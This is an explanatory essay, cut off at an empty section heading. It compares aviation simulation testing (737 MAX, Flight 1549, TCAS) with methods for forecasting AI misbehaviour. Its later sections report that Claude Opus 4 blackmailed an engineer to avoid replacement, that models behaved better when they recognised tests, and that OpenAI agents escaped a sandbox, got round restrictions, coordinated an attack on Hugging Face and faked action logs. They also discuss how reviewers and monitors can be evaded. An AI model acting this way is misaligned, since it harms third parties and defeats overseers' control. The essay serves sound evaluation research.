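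Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that automatically pushes the nose down, reproduced the stabilizer movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a sensor gave false readings, killing 346 people. The false readings activated MCAS, but they also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The crews had to work out which of several apparent emergencies to deal with first.

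The same fault had affected one of the aircraft on its previous flight. That crew went through three checklists, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely. On the next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 automatic movements over six minutes before the aircraft crashed.

Boeing told the NTSB that its tests concerned how pilots responded to the stabiliser's movement, whatever had caused it. This has some logic, since one test can then represent many faults. In Pearl's terms, Boeing applied the action step to the stabiliser. Setting its movement directly disconnects it from its usual causes, so the test omits the other effects of those causes. That does no harm if the other effects are irrelevant to the result. Here, they were the alarms, which could change the pilot responses that Boeing wanted to measure.

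Repeating the tests did not help. After Boeing decided in March 2016 to extend MCAS to lower speeds, pilots assessed the hazards again in a simulator, and the ratings stayed the same.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. A better test might still have missed the danger, because test pilots who expected a fault might have coped with the alarms too. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert that a fault could produce, and to develop reliable methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had found the existing methods unsatisfactory in 2002, 16 years before the first crash.

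### Could Flight 1549 have reached a runway?

In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived. Investigators wanted to know whether the aircraft could have glided to a runway instead.

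That April, the NTSB and representatives of Airbus, the airline, a pilots' union and the French accident investigators ran simulations in Toulouse. They reproduced the weather, the aircraft's weight and its path up to the loss of thrust. Pilots made 20 attempts to reach a runway, and the group discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. In eight of the other 15, the pilot turned immediately and landed successfully.

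| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings after an immediate turn |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, New Jersey | 2 | 1 |

In one run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back towards runway 13 and did not reach it. It is unclear from the accident report whether this run is one of the 15.

The NTSB considered the immediate turn unrealistic because a real crew needs time to recognise how much thrust it has lost and decide what to do. The pilots in Toulouse had been fully briefed on what was about to happen. On the real flight, the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines because he did not know how badly they were damaged. Sullenberger said turning towards LaGuardia would have been irrevocable, and a direct return would have taken the aircraft over Manhattan.

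A single failed run is weak evidence, since a pilot with an even chance of success would fail half the time. But the flight data make the failure believable. At about 190 knots, an aircraft travels nearly two nautical miles in 35 seconds, and the end of the nearest LaGuardia runway was about 4.5 miles away when the birds hit. The aircraft also lost about 1,400 feet in the 40 seconds after its peak of 3,060 feet. Several runs at each of several delays would have been better evidence, because they would have shown how quickly the chance of reaching a runway fell as the delay grew.

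Before the NTSB published its conclusions, CBS News, citing investigation documents, reported that the aircraft would have "barely" made it back if Sullenberger had turned at once. It added that he would have had almost no time to assess the situation and could not have known that the attempt would succeed. Without that context, a headline about what the aircraft could do would read as criticism of the captain.

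Even pilots who knew what was coming failed several of the simulated attempts, and a real failure could have meant crashing into a city. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave the best chance that the accident would be survivable. That judgement accounts for the consequences of failure as well as its probability.

The investigators also used the simulator to test the water landing assumed in the aircraft's certification, which pilots could rarely achieve. The criteria were based on the aircraft touching down on a path only half a degree below horizontal. In 11 of 12 usable runs, the descent was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, and Sullenberger's actual descent had been 3.4. In the other run, an Airbus test pilot managed a shallower descent by approaching fast and levelling off a few feet above the water.

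### Which practices could AI developers copy?

Aviation has extended its method to aircraft without a pilot on board. *Safety Analysis Methodology for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Collision Avoidance Systems* (Kuchar, 2005) describes a certification process that depends on a statistically valid estimate of the systems' performance. Several parts of the method would also work for AI systems outside aviation.

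The easiest practice to copy from aviation is counting unresolved and induced harm separately. Suppose a company adds a filter to stop a chatbot from answering dangerous requests. It can run the same conversations with and without the filter, then count the dangerous answers that still get through (unresolved harm) and the cases in which the filter causes harm (induced harm), for example by blocking advice on how to treat an overdose. When the company updates the filter, it can compare the old and new versions in the same way, as Espindle and colleagues did with two versions of TCAS.

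Developers can also copy aviation's practice of testing what happens when people do not respond as planned. Companies often rely on a human to stop an AI agent that starts to do damage. The 737 MAX suggests that a test of this safeguard should start with a realistic fault in the agent and include all the messages the fault would produce, because responding to a single clear warning is much easier. Flight 1549 suggests that the person being tested should not know in advance which fault to expect, and that a simulated rescue should include a realistic delay before anyone acts.

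ICAO's practice of prescribing the test is harder to copy for AI, because developers could train their systems to pass the test. Annex 10 offers a partial solution, which is to publish the probabilities from which testers draw new encounters each time. A developer then cannot memorise the cases, but can still tune its system to that mix of situations.

Other practices depend on data that AI developers and their regulators mostly lack. Lincoln Laboratory built its model from radar records, so it did not need a TCAS manufacturer's permission or logs. It also compared the simulated encounters with 10,702 flight paths from encounters in which TCAS had given instructions, and found a similar share of aircraft in level flight. In the United States, aircraft operators must report certain TCAS instructions to the NTSB (Rosenkrans, 2011). Conversations with a chatbot are private, and the company that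 runs it usually holds the only full record.

Aircraft encounters are also simpler to describe than chatbot conversations. A few dozen numbers specify two flight paths, and everyone can agree on whether the aircraft passed within 100 feet, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. Pilots do not try to defeat TCAS, but some users work hard to get around a chatbot's safeguards and will change their methods when the company changes its filter.

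Air traffic changes slowly enough for a statistical model of it to remain useful for years. The American model of the early 1990s was out of date by 2008, partly because of the growth of regional jets and closer spacing at high altitude. People's use of AI systems can change within months, and the systems change too, so a statistical model of that use would need far more frequent updates.

Driverless cars are closer to aviation, because their encounters are physical and a collision is easy to recognise. American companies must report their crashes, but roads have no equivalent of aviation's national radar record, which includes encounters that ended safely. A public body could start building one with roadside cameras at a representative sample of junctions. Regulators could then draw test cases from ordinary traffic without relying on the tested company's logs.

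## Can simulations predict how a language model will behave in use?

Aviation researchers draw their test encounters from recorded traffic, so they know roughly how often each kind occurs. Researchers who look for dangerous behaviour in language models have mostly invented their cases. An invented case can show that a model can do harm under stated conditions, but not how often it will do so in use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that produces a rate of occurrence, because it starts from real conversations.

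### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known invented cases come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2025 its researchers placed 16 language models in fictional companies and gave them harmless business goals, access to invented confidential information and tools for sending emails, according to *Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. All 16 models showed some form of what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent acts against the organisation it works for. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes a scenario from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4, in which the model read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

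Anthropic also sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by what the model wrote about its situation. It resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If the statements reflect what drove the behaviour, a test that looks like a test will make a model seem safer than it is. But the researchers did not assign the statements at random, so whatever led the model to write them may also have affected what it did next. A better experiment would change only one detail that makes the scenario look more or less real.

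Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, criticise this kind of research more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every exchange between another chimpanzee and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

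A scenario can prompt a language model in the same way. Summerfield and colleagues point out that, by Anthropic's account, the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They distinguish a model's capability to do something from its propensity, meaning whether it tends to do it without being steered. The blackmail runs demonstrate the capability but provide little evidence about the propensity.

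Summerfield and colleagues also want control conditions. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model might waver similarly if told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, but this would not be a safety concern. Testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario would show how much of the result comes from contradictory instructions. They praise a different Anthropic study for changing only whether the supposed user was on the free or the paid tier.

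One objection is that a single example is enough if the worry is the worst case. Summerfield and colleagues reply that without repetition nobody can tell a tendency from a fluke, just as one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player is a cheat. This is less of a problem for the blackmail study, which repeated its scenarios and counted the results. A company deciding whether to let an AI agent read its email unsupervised also needs to know that blackmail is possible. Part of the study's aim was to persuade policymakers. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the exercise was meant to give them "results that are visceral enough to land with people". But a scenario chosen because it is vivid is unlikely to be typical.

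The result can't be turned into a rate without knowing how often such situations arise in use, which the experiment doesn't measure. If a model blackmails people in half of these situations, and one agent task in 10,000 creates one, blackmail will occur once in 20,000 tasks, but if only one task in 100 million creates one, it will occur once in 200 million.

Good results are also limited to the kind of case tested. Every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the agentic misalignment test, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic achieved this partly by training the models on stories in which fictional AI characters face similar dilemmas, choose differently and explain why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments as a case study, and the zero scores after this training also cover only one kind of case. *Agentic Misalignment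 in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since reported four more staged failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Staged scenarios are more useful for comparing models, because the scenario stays the same and only the model changes. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. That is a reason for more caution with the new model, even though nobody knows how often it will have the chance to carry out such an attack in use.

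### Breaking into a network with nobody watching

Some staged tests are only meant to measure capability. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one from December 2026, in which OpenAI's models attacked a simulated company network. The institute had given the network stronger security than its earlier simulated networks and had not deliberately left a way in. Both Astra models broke in without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

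Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the true rate on this network is probably higher than 78%.

But nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute had previously acknowledged that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and did not penalise an attacker for setting off alerts. The number of successful attacks in use would be roughly

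attempts × chance that the safeguards fail × chance of success against a defended network.

The test provides evidence only about the last of these, and in easier conditions. Suppose people make 10,000 attempts a year. If the safeguards fail once in 100 attempts and half of the resulting attacks succeed, there are 50 successful attacks a year. If the safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts and one in 20 of the resulting attacks succeeds, there is one successful attack every two years. The test result, 12 wins out of 12 on an undefended network, is compatible with either rate.

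These conditions are reasonable for a capability test, because a criminal might get round the safeguards or steal the model. They also make a failure more informative than a success, because a model that can't break in with no monitoring and its safeguards off is unlikely to manage it with both in place. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are therefore fairly reassuring, at least about attackers who give it similar tools and time.

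### Forecasting from real conversations

OpenAI's method, which it calls deployment simulation, avoids inventing situations by borrowing them from an earlier model's users. Williams and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, cut each conversation off there and have the unreleased model write the next reply.
2. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
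3. They add any important new kinds to the list and fix the instructions for a grader, another language model that labels each reply. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault, and they freeze it.
4. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

If 20 of 200,000 simulated replies contain a certain fault, for example, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

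The method avoids most of the problems with log replay by stopping after a single reply, before the user can react to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. However, the earlier replies in each conversation still come from the old model. If conversations with the new model tend to develop differently over ten exchanges, the old model's conversations will not include the situations that result.

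### Were the forecasts right?

The main test was the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and nine were behaviours such as deceiving the user or inventing facts. They then graded about 700,000 real conversations from the second and third weeks after release.

They first checked whether the simulation correctly predicted which faults would become more common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover only forbidden content. Of the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction for 12 and the difficult prompts for seven.

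This comparison makes the simulation look somewhat better than it is. The 13 cases come from three releases, and the researchers made the predictions for two of those releases retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, the only release predicted in advance, the simulation was right in all four cases and the difficult prompts in two. Random guessing between two directions would get all four right one time in 16. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, because the extremism prompts never produced a failure in any model and so predicted no change. Failing to predict a direction is a weakness in a forecasting tool, but it is different from predicting the wrong one. In the ten cases where the difficult prompts predicted a direction, they were right seven times and the simulation nine.

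Forecasting the actual rates was harder. The table shows three of the better forecasts and three of the worst, all per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
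| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. It predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. Its largest error was in predicting calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

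The researchers' main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a very simple forecast, namely that each rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome. If a forecast gives a fault the probability *p*, and the fault then occurs in *K* of *N* replies, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The *p*-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three.

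That result fails to show an advantage for the simulation, but it does not prove that there is none. Three categories dominate the average. The simulation did much worse than the simple forecast on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. Excluding only fabricated facts would put the simulation ahead, while excluding only lying about tools would put it much further behind.

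Williams and colleagues note that the simulation did better where it was most needed. It beat the simple forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed, and nobody knows in advance which categories will change. The simulation is still useful because, unlike a forecast of no change, it can warn that a rate may change.

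OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of predicted and real rates across three releases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some faults are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and 0.87 for the old model's rates. The typical error is more informative. Half of the forecasts across the three releases were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate.

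### When did OpenAI make the forecasts?

OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered, but Williams and colleagues registered forecasts twice. They registered the first set on 6 March, before the release. Afterwards they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, then looked at the real results on 21 April. The categories, scoring and statistical tests stayed the same.

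The researchers had not seen the results, so they could not adjust the new forecasts to fit them. But the April version came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 in March. The version it had then did not clearly beat either the simple forecast, which it beat in 11 of 20 categories (*p* = 0.64), or the difficult prompts (*p* = 0.13).

After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which favoured the simulation. One had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which weakened the simple forecast. Correcting both mistakes raised the *p*-value against the simple forecast from 0.20 to 0.66, and the one against the difficult prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. The researchers say that the result against the difficult prompts should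 no longer count as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. They published all three versions of the analysis, so readers can see how much the conclusion depended on the copying error.

### The simulator or the conversations?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real service, or because people's conversations have changed since the old model was in use. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by adding a run in the simulator in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own real conversations.

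Suppose GPT-5.4 has a fault 4 times per 100,000 replies when it is simulated on the old conversations, 5 times when it is simulated on the new ones, and 20 times in reality. The first two figures come from the same simulator, so the difference between 4 and 5 is due to the conversations. The last two come from the same kind of conversation, so the difference between 5 and 20 is due to the simulator. Multiplying the ratios gives the total error:

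4/20 = (4/5) × (5/20).

The two errors can also cancel out. If the figures were 10, 5 and 10, the forecast would be exactly right even though each part was wrong by a factor of two.

In the real data, the simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main reason was that they generated replies with different software from that used to run ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Imperfect tools may also have contributed, particularly to the error for calculator hacking, which requires a browser. Chance can't explain the error in the calculator hacking forecast, because 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the real rate but only three or four at the forecast rate.

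OpenAI considers this good news, because a faulty simulator is easier to fix than a change in habits. A company can also look for such faults at any time by simulating its current model on that model's own conversations. Any clear gap between the simulated and real rates must then come from the simulator or from chance.

The conversations mattered less partly because the models were so similar. GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 by about three months and had much the same role. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. People would make different requests of a model that could suddenly do a week's work. Even for a single model, rates often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, so the researchers now think it would be better to sample only the most recent conversations.

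### Can the model tell that it is in a simulation?

The blackmail runs suggest why evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make a forecast unreliable. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass those tests but can still behave badly in use.

Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test. They searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was being tested for alignment. They also searched the chain of thought for "metagaming", any reasoning about how others will check or score the model's work.

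| Measure | Real use | Deployment simulation | Staged tests of scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classed as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| Says it is being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

The staged tests are easy to spot. Even ordinary programming and mathematics tests were recognisable as tests at least 98.9% of the time, often because they used exam-style questions or asked for a file with a name like "solution". The researchers' monitor also judged that reasoning about being tested substantially affected what the model did in the scheming tests, whereas the average effect in real and simulated use was close to zero.

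Summerfield and colleagues would object to calling the first measure awareness. A model that can sort transcripts into tests and real conversations does not necessarily apply that distinction to its own situation while it is working. The objection applies less to the other two measures, because they concern what the model wrote during the task. But they miss anything that affected the model's behaviour without appearing in its written reasoning.

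In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 answered conversations that it had taken part in. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model took part in, and the change of style might let the new model recognise the simulation. The GPT-5.4 results are reassuring on this point, because GPT-5.4 mentioned being tested 2.7 times per 100,000 replies in the simulation and 2.2 times in use.

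GPT-5.2 mentioned tests less often in simulation than in real use, which is slightly odd. A reply below the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggests that models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens more in real use. If so, the simulation raised less suspicion only because it had too few of these problems.

### Agents that use tools

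Simulation is much harder when the model uses tools. A programming agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on the state of the outside world at that moment. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the harm the company wants to forecast.

OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. The second model had access to a record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only network services. If the new agent ran the same command as the original agent, the second model could return the same result.

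To measure realism, they showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time, but with everything available, this rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

This is a good result, but the judge and the imitator were both based on GPT-5.4 and may share blind spots. A convincing continuation can also be wrong, as with the driving world models that produced plausible video of a street without the red car. And, as in log replay, the record of the original task is less useful if the new agent takes a different route. As a more direct check, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks and found rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. They also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Comparing that forecast with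 GPT-5.5's real behaviour would be a stronger test, but the paper does not include this comparison.

### Rare faults and missing users

OpenAI says its experiments could not measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Yet a failure that occurs once in ten million messages would happen about 100 times a day in a service that handled a billion messages daily.

Forecasts are uncertain even for faults whose rate is somewhat above the limit. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, so their extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 must have been based on two or three replies.

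They could simulate risky conversations more often and correct for it afterwards, as testers of automated cars do with importance sampling. That works only if the old conversations contain the dangerous situations. Conversations with a chatbot that couldn't send emails can't show whether its successor would email a blackmail threat. Staged scenarios are better for finding that out, though they don't measure how often it would happen in use.

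Faults that nobody has listed are even harder to predict. The researchers' audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. They conclude that any unlisted kind occurred at most about once in 35,000 replies, assuming that the auditor notices every kind of fault that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is weak. The auditor would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is one fairly common fault, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the check.

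The forecasts also leave out many users. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, and companies that build products on OpenAI's models. People may well save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats. The check after release excludes the same kinds of conversations, so it would not reveal this problem.

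It would not reveal a bad grader either. If the grader misses half of all lies in both the simulated and the real conversations, a forecast of 100 per 100,000 will seem accurate when the true rate is 200. OpenAI had validated its graders before using them here, but some of the labels depend on the model's chain of thought. To detect a fabricated fact, for example, the grader must find reasoning in which the model indicates that the claim is untrue. A later model that lies just as often but reasons less openly could appear to lie less.

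### Forecasts by outsiders

Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, in place of OpenAI's private data. Participants got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these and had each of three newer models write the final reply. The resulting forecasts of fault rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

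Individual forecasts can be much less accurate than the average suggests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a new model is twice as bad as the last. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely connected with agents and tools. This is unsurprising because two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

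Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Grading without it made little difference for most faults, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models in both rankings, theirs agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes scenarios. Ordinary conversations may therefore carry some information about dangerous behaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as overconfidence and poor judgement about when to refuse. They also acknowledge that the grader was an OpenAI model and might have favoured other OpenAI models. A second grader gave nearly the same ranking, but it was an OpenAI model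 too.

An outsider who wants to make a forecast before release still needs the developer to provide the model. Nobody has published a comparison between WildChat forecasts and the rates in real use for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll recommend that each company make that comparison with its own private data, which it could do without releasing any conversations.

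## Can a developer show that a missing safeguard would have prevented an incident?

No one can check a claim that a missing safeguard would have prevented a past incident against later events, the way they can check a forecast about a new model. The developer also usually knows exactly what went wrong before running the simulation.

### Uber's repaired software

Uber made such a claim about the 2018 Tempe crash, saying that newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB, Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, six months after the crash. The new software classified the victim, a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and avoided the crash.

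The claim that the car could have braked in time is easy to believe. Four seconds before the impact, it was about 75 metres away and travelling at 45 mph, so it could have stopped by decelerating at less than 3 m/s². If it had started braking two seconds later, a little over 5 m/s² would still have been enough, and the police found that the car could brake at 9 m/s² on that road. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the software would have recognised the pedestrian and predicted her path.

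The software in the car had done neither. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for a second because Uber had worried that false alarms would cause violent braking.

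Uber had changed all of this by September. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the new version also contained other changes, so the simulation cannot show which change made the difference. Uber's engineers also knew which crash the software had to avoid. The result is good evidence that they had repaired the known faults, but poor evidence about the system Uber had put on the road in March, which killed someone. Uber did not need the crash to learn about jaywalkers, because its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and it trained its operators to expect people crossing there. Uber had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash, which counts in its favour, though the NTSB does not specify which ones.

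The rerun also leaves out the side effects of the fix. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it stopped holding back the brakes, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop. At 45 mph a car needs more than three times the distance to stop, so the software has to decide much earlier, on poorer information. Software that brakes for every uncertain object would also have avoided the Tempe crash, but it would cause repeated rear-end collisions.

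### A safeguard that already existed

The Volvo that Uber had converted came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's self-driving system switched off whenever that system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on, varying the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

This is better evidence about a missing safeguard, because Volvo had built the braking system before the crash and could not have tuned it to this case. Volvo had its own reputation to protect, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours the system at night. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded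 only that the standard car "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

Uber could not simply have left the system on, because its own radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems before testing resumed that December, so the safeguard was feasible. But the simulation assumes they had already solved them by March.

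### OpenAI's three claims

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of an environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes three claims about those safeguards:

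- Agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" when they run with the production version of ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.
- An automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before the agent carries them out, would have flagged many of the dangerous ones.
- The monitor that OpenAI now uses to read its models' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

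All three safeguards existed in some form before the incident, which puts OpenAI in a better position than Uber. But a company that had an effective safeguard and left it off also has more to explain. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

### Production instructions

OpenAI tested the first claim by rerunning agents so they could respond to the new instructions. This is the right kind of experiment, but OpenAI designed it after the incident and has published very little about it. OpenAI names the ChatGPT setup in its post. In its technical report, it describes a similar result for the programming agent Codex and calls the experiments preliminary. It doesn't name the model tested in either document. OpenAI stopped running the main research model on 25 July, so the figure may come from a different model.

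"Can drop" could also describe the best result rather than the typical one. If half of the agents compromised infrastructure without the production setup, a hundredfold drop would mean that one in 200 did so with it. OpenAI would need about 600 runs without a single compromise to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. It has not published the number of runs or either rate.

Even if a safeguard really does make each agent 100 times less likely to cause an incident, it won't necessarily make an incident 100 times less likely overall. Suppose OpenAI runs 10,000 agents and each independently has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a break-in. At least one will almost certainly do so. If the safeguard cuts each agent's chance to 1 in 10,000, the probability that at least one starts a break-in is still about 63%.

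The real agents did not act independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside investigation of the incident, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hundreds switched to the attack after one agent found a way in and another confirmed that it worked. One determined agent could therefore have drawn in others despite better instructions. But the group achieved things that a single agent probably could not have, so the attack might have stalled with far fewer willing agents. OpenAI does not say whether its new test included a message board.

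There is some reason to doubt that the agents would have followed added instructions. Their original instructions already told them to use only one specified vulnerability for each task, and many worked hard to get round that restriction. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the incident, objects to describing such production measures as reducing misalignment, because they may suppress the symptoms without changing the model's underlying tendencies. That distinction matters less for whether this attack would have happened than for whether the same model would be safe when the instructions are missing or another agent contradicts them.

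### An automatic reviewer

For the second claim, OpenAI ran its reviewer on records of what the agents had done. According to the technical report, these experiments, also preliminary, showed that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI does not say whether it used the July version of the reviewer or a later one, or how it chose the records.

This test has the same weakness as log replay, because a real agent could have tried something else after the reviewer blocked its action. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. If a reviewer blocks 90% of dangerous actions and an agent makes ten separate attempts, at least one gets through about 65% of the time. An attack that needs several dangerous steps in a row is harder to complete, but the agents could share whatever worked.

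The reviewer might also have received false information. Wijk and colleagues found that agents faked parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders or monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and anyone who reruns a safeguard on these transcripts needs to know which is right.

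OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the reviewer. Every record OpenAI describes testing came from the incident, so a reviewer that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. This is a serious problem in a hacking test, because the task consists of actions that would be alarming anywhere else. The classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests in OpenAI's products would also have flagged the agents' work, but they would have interfered with the test OpenAI wanted to run.

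### The monitor

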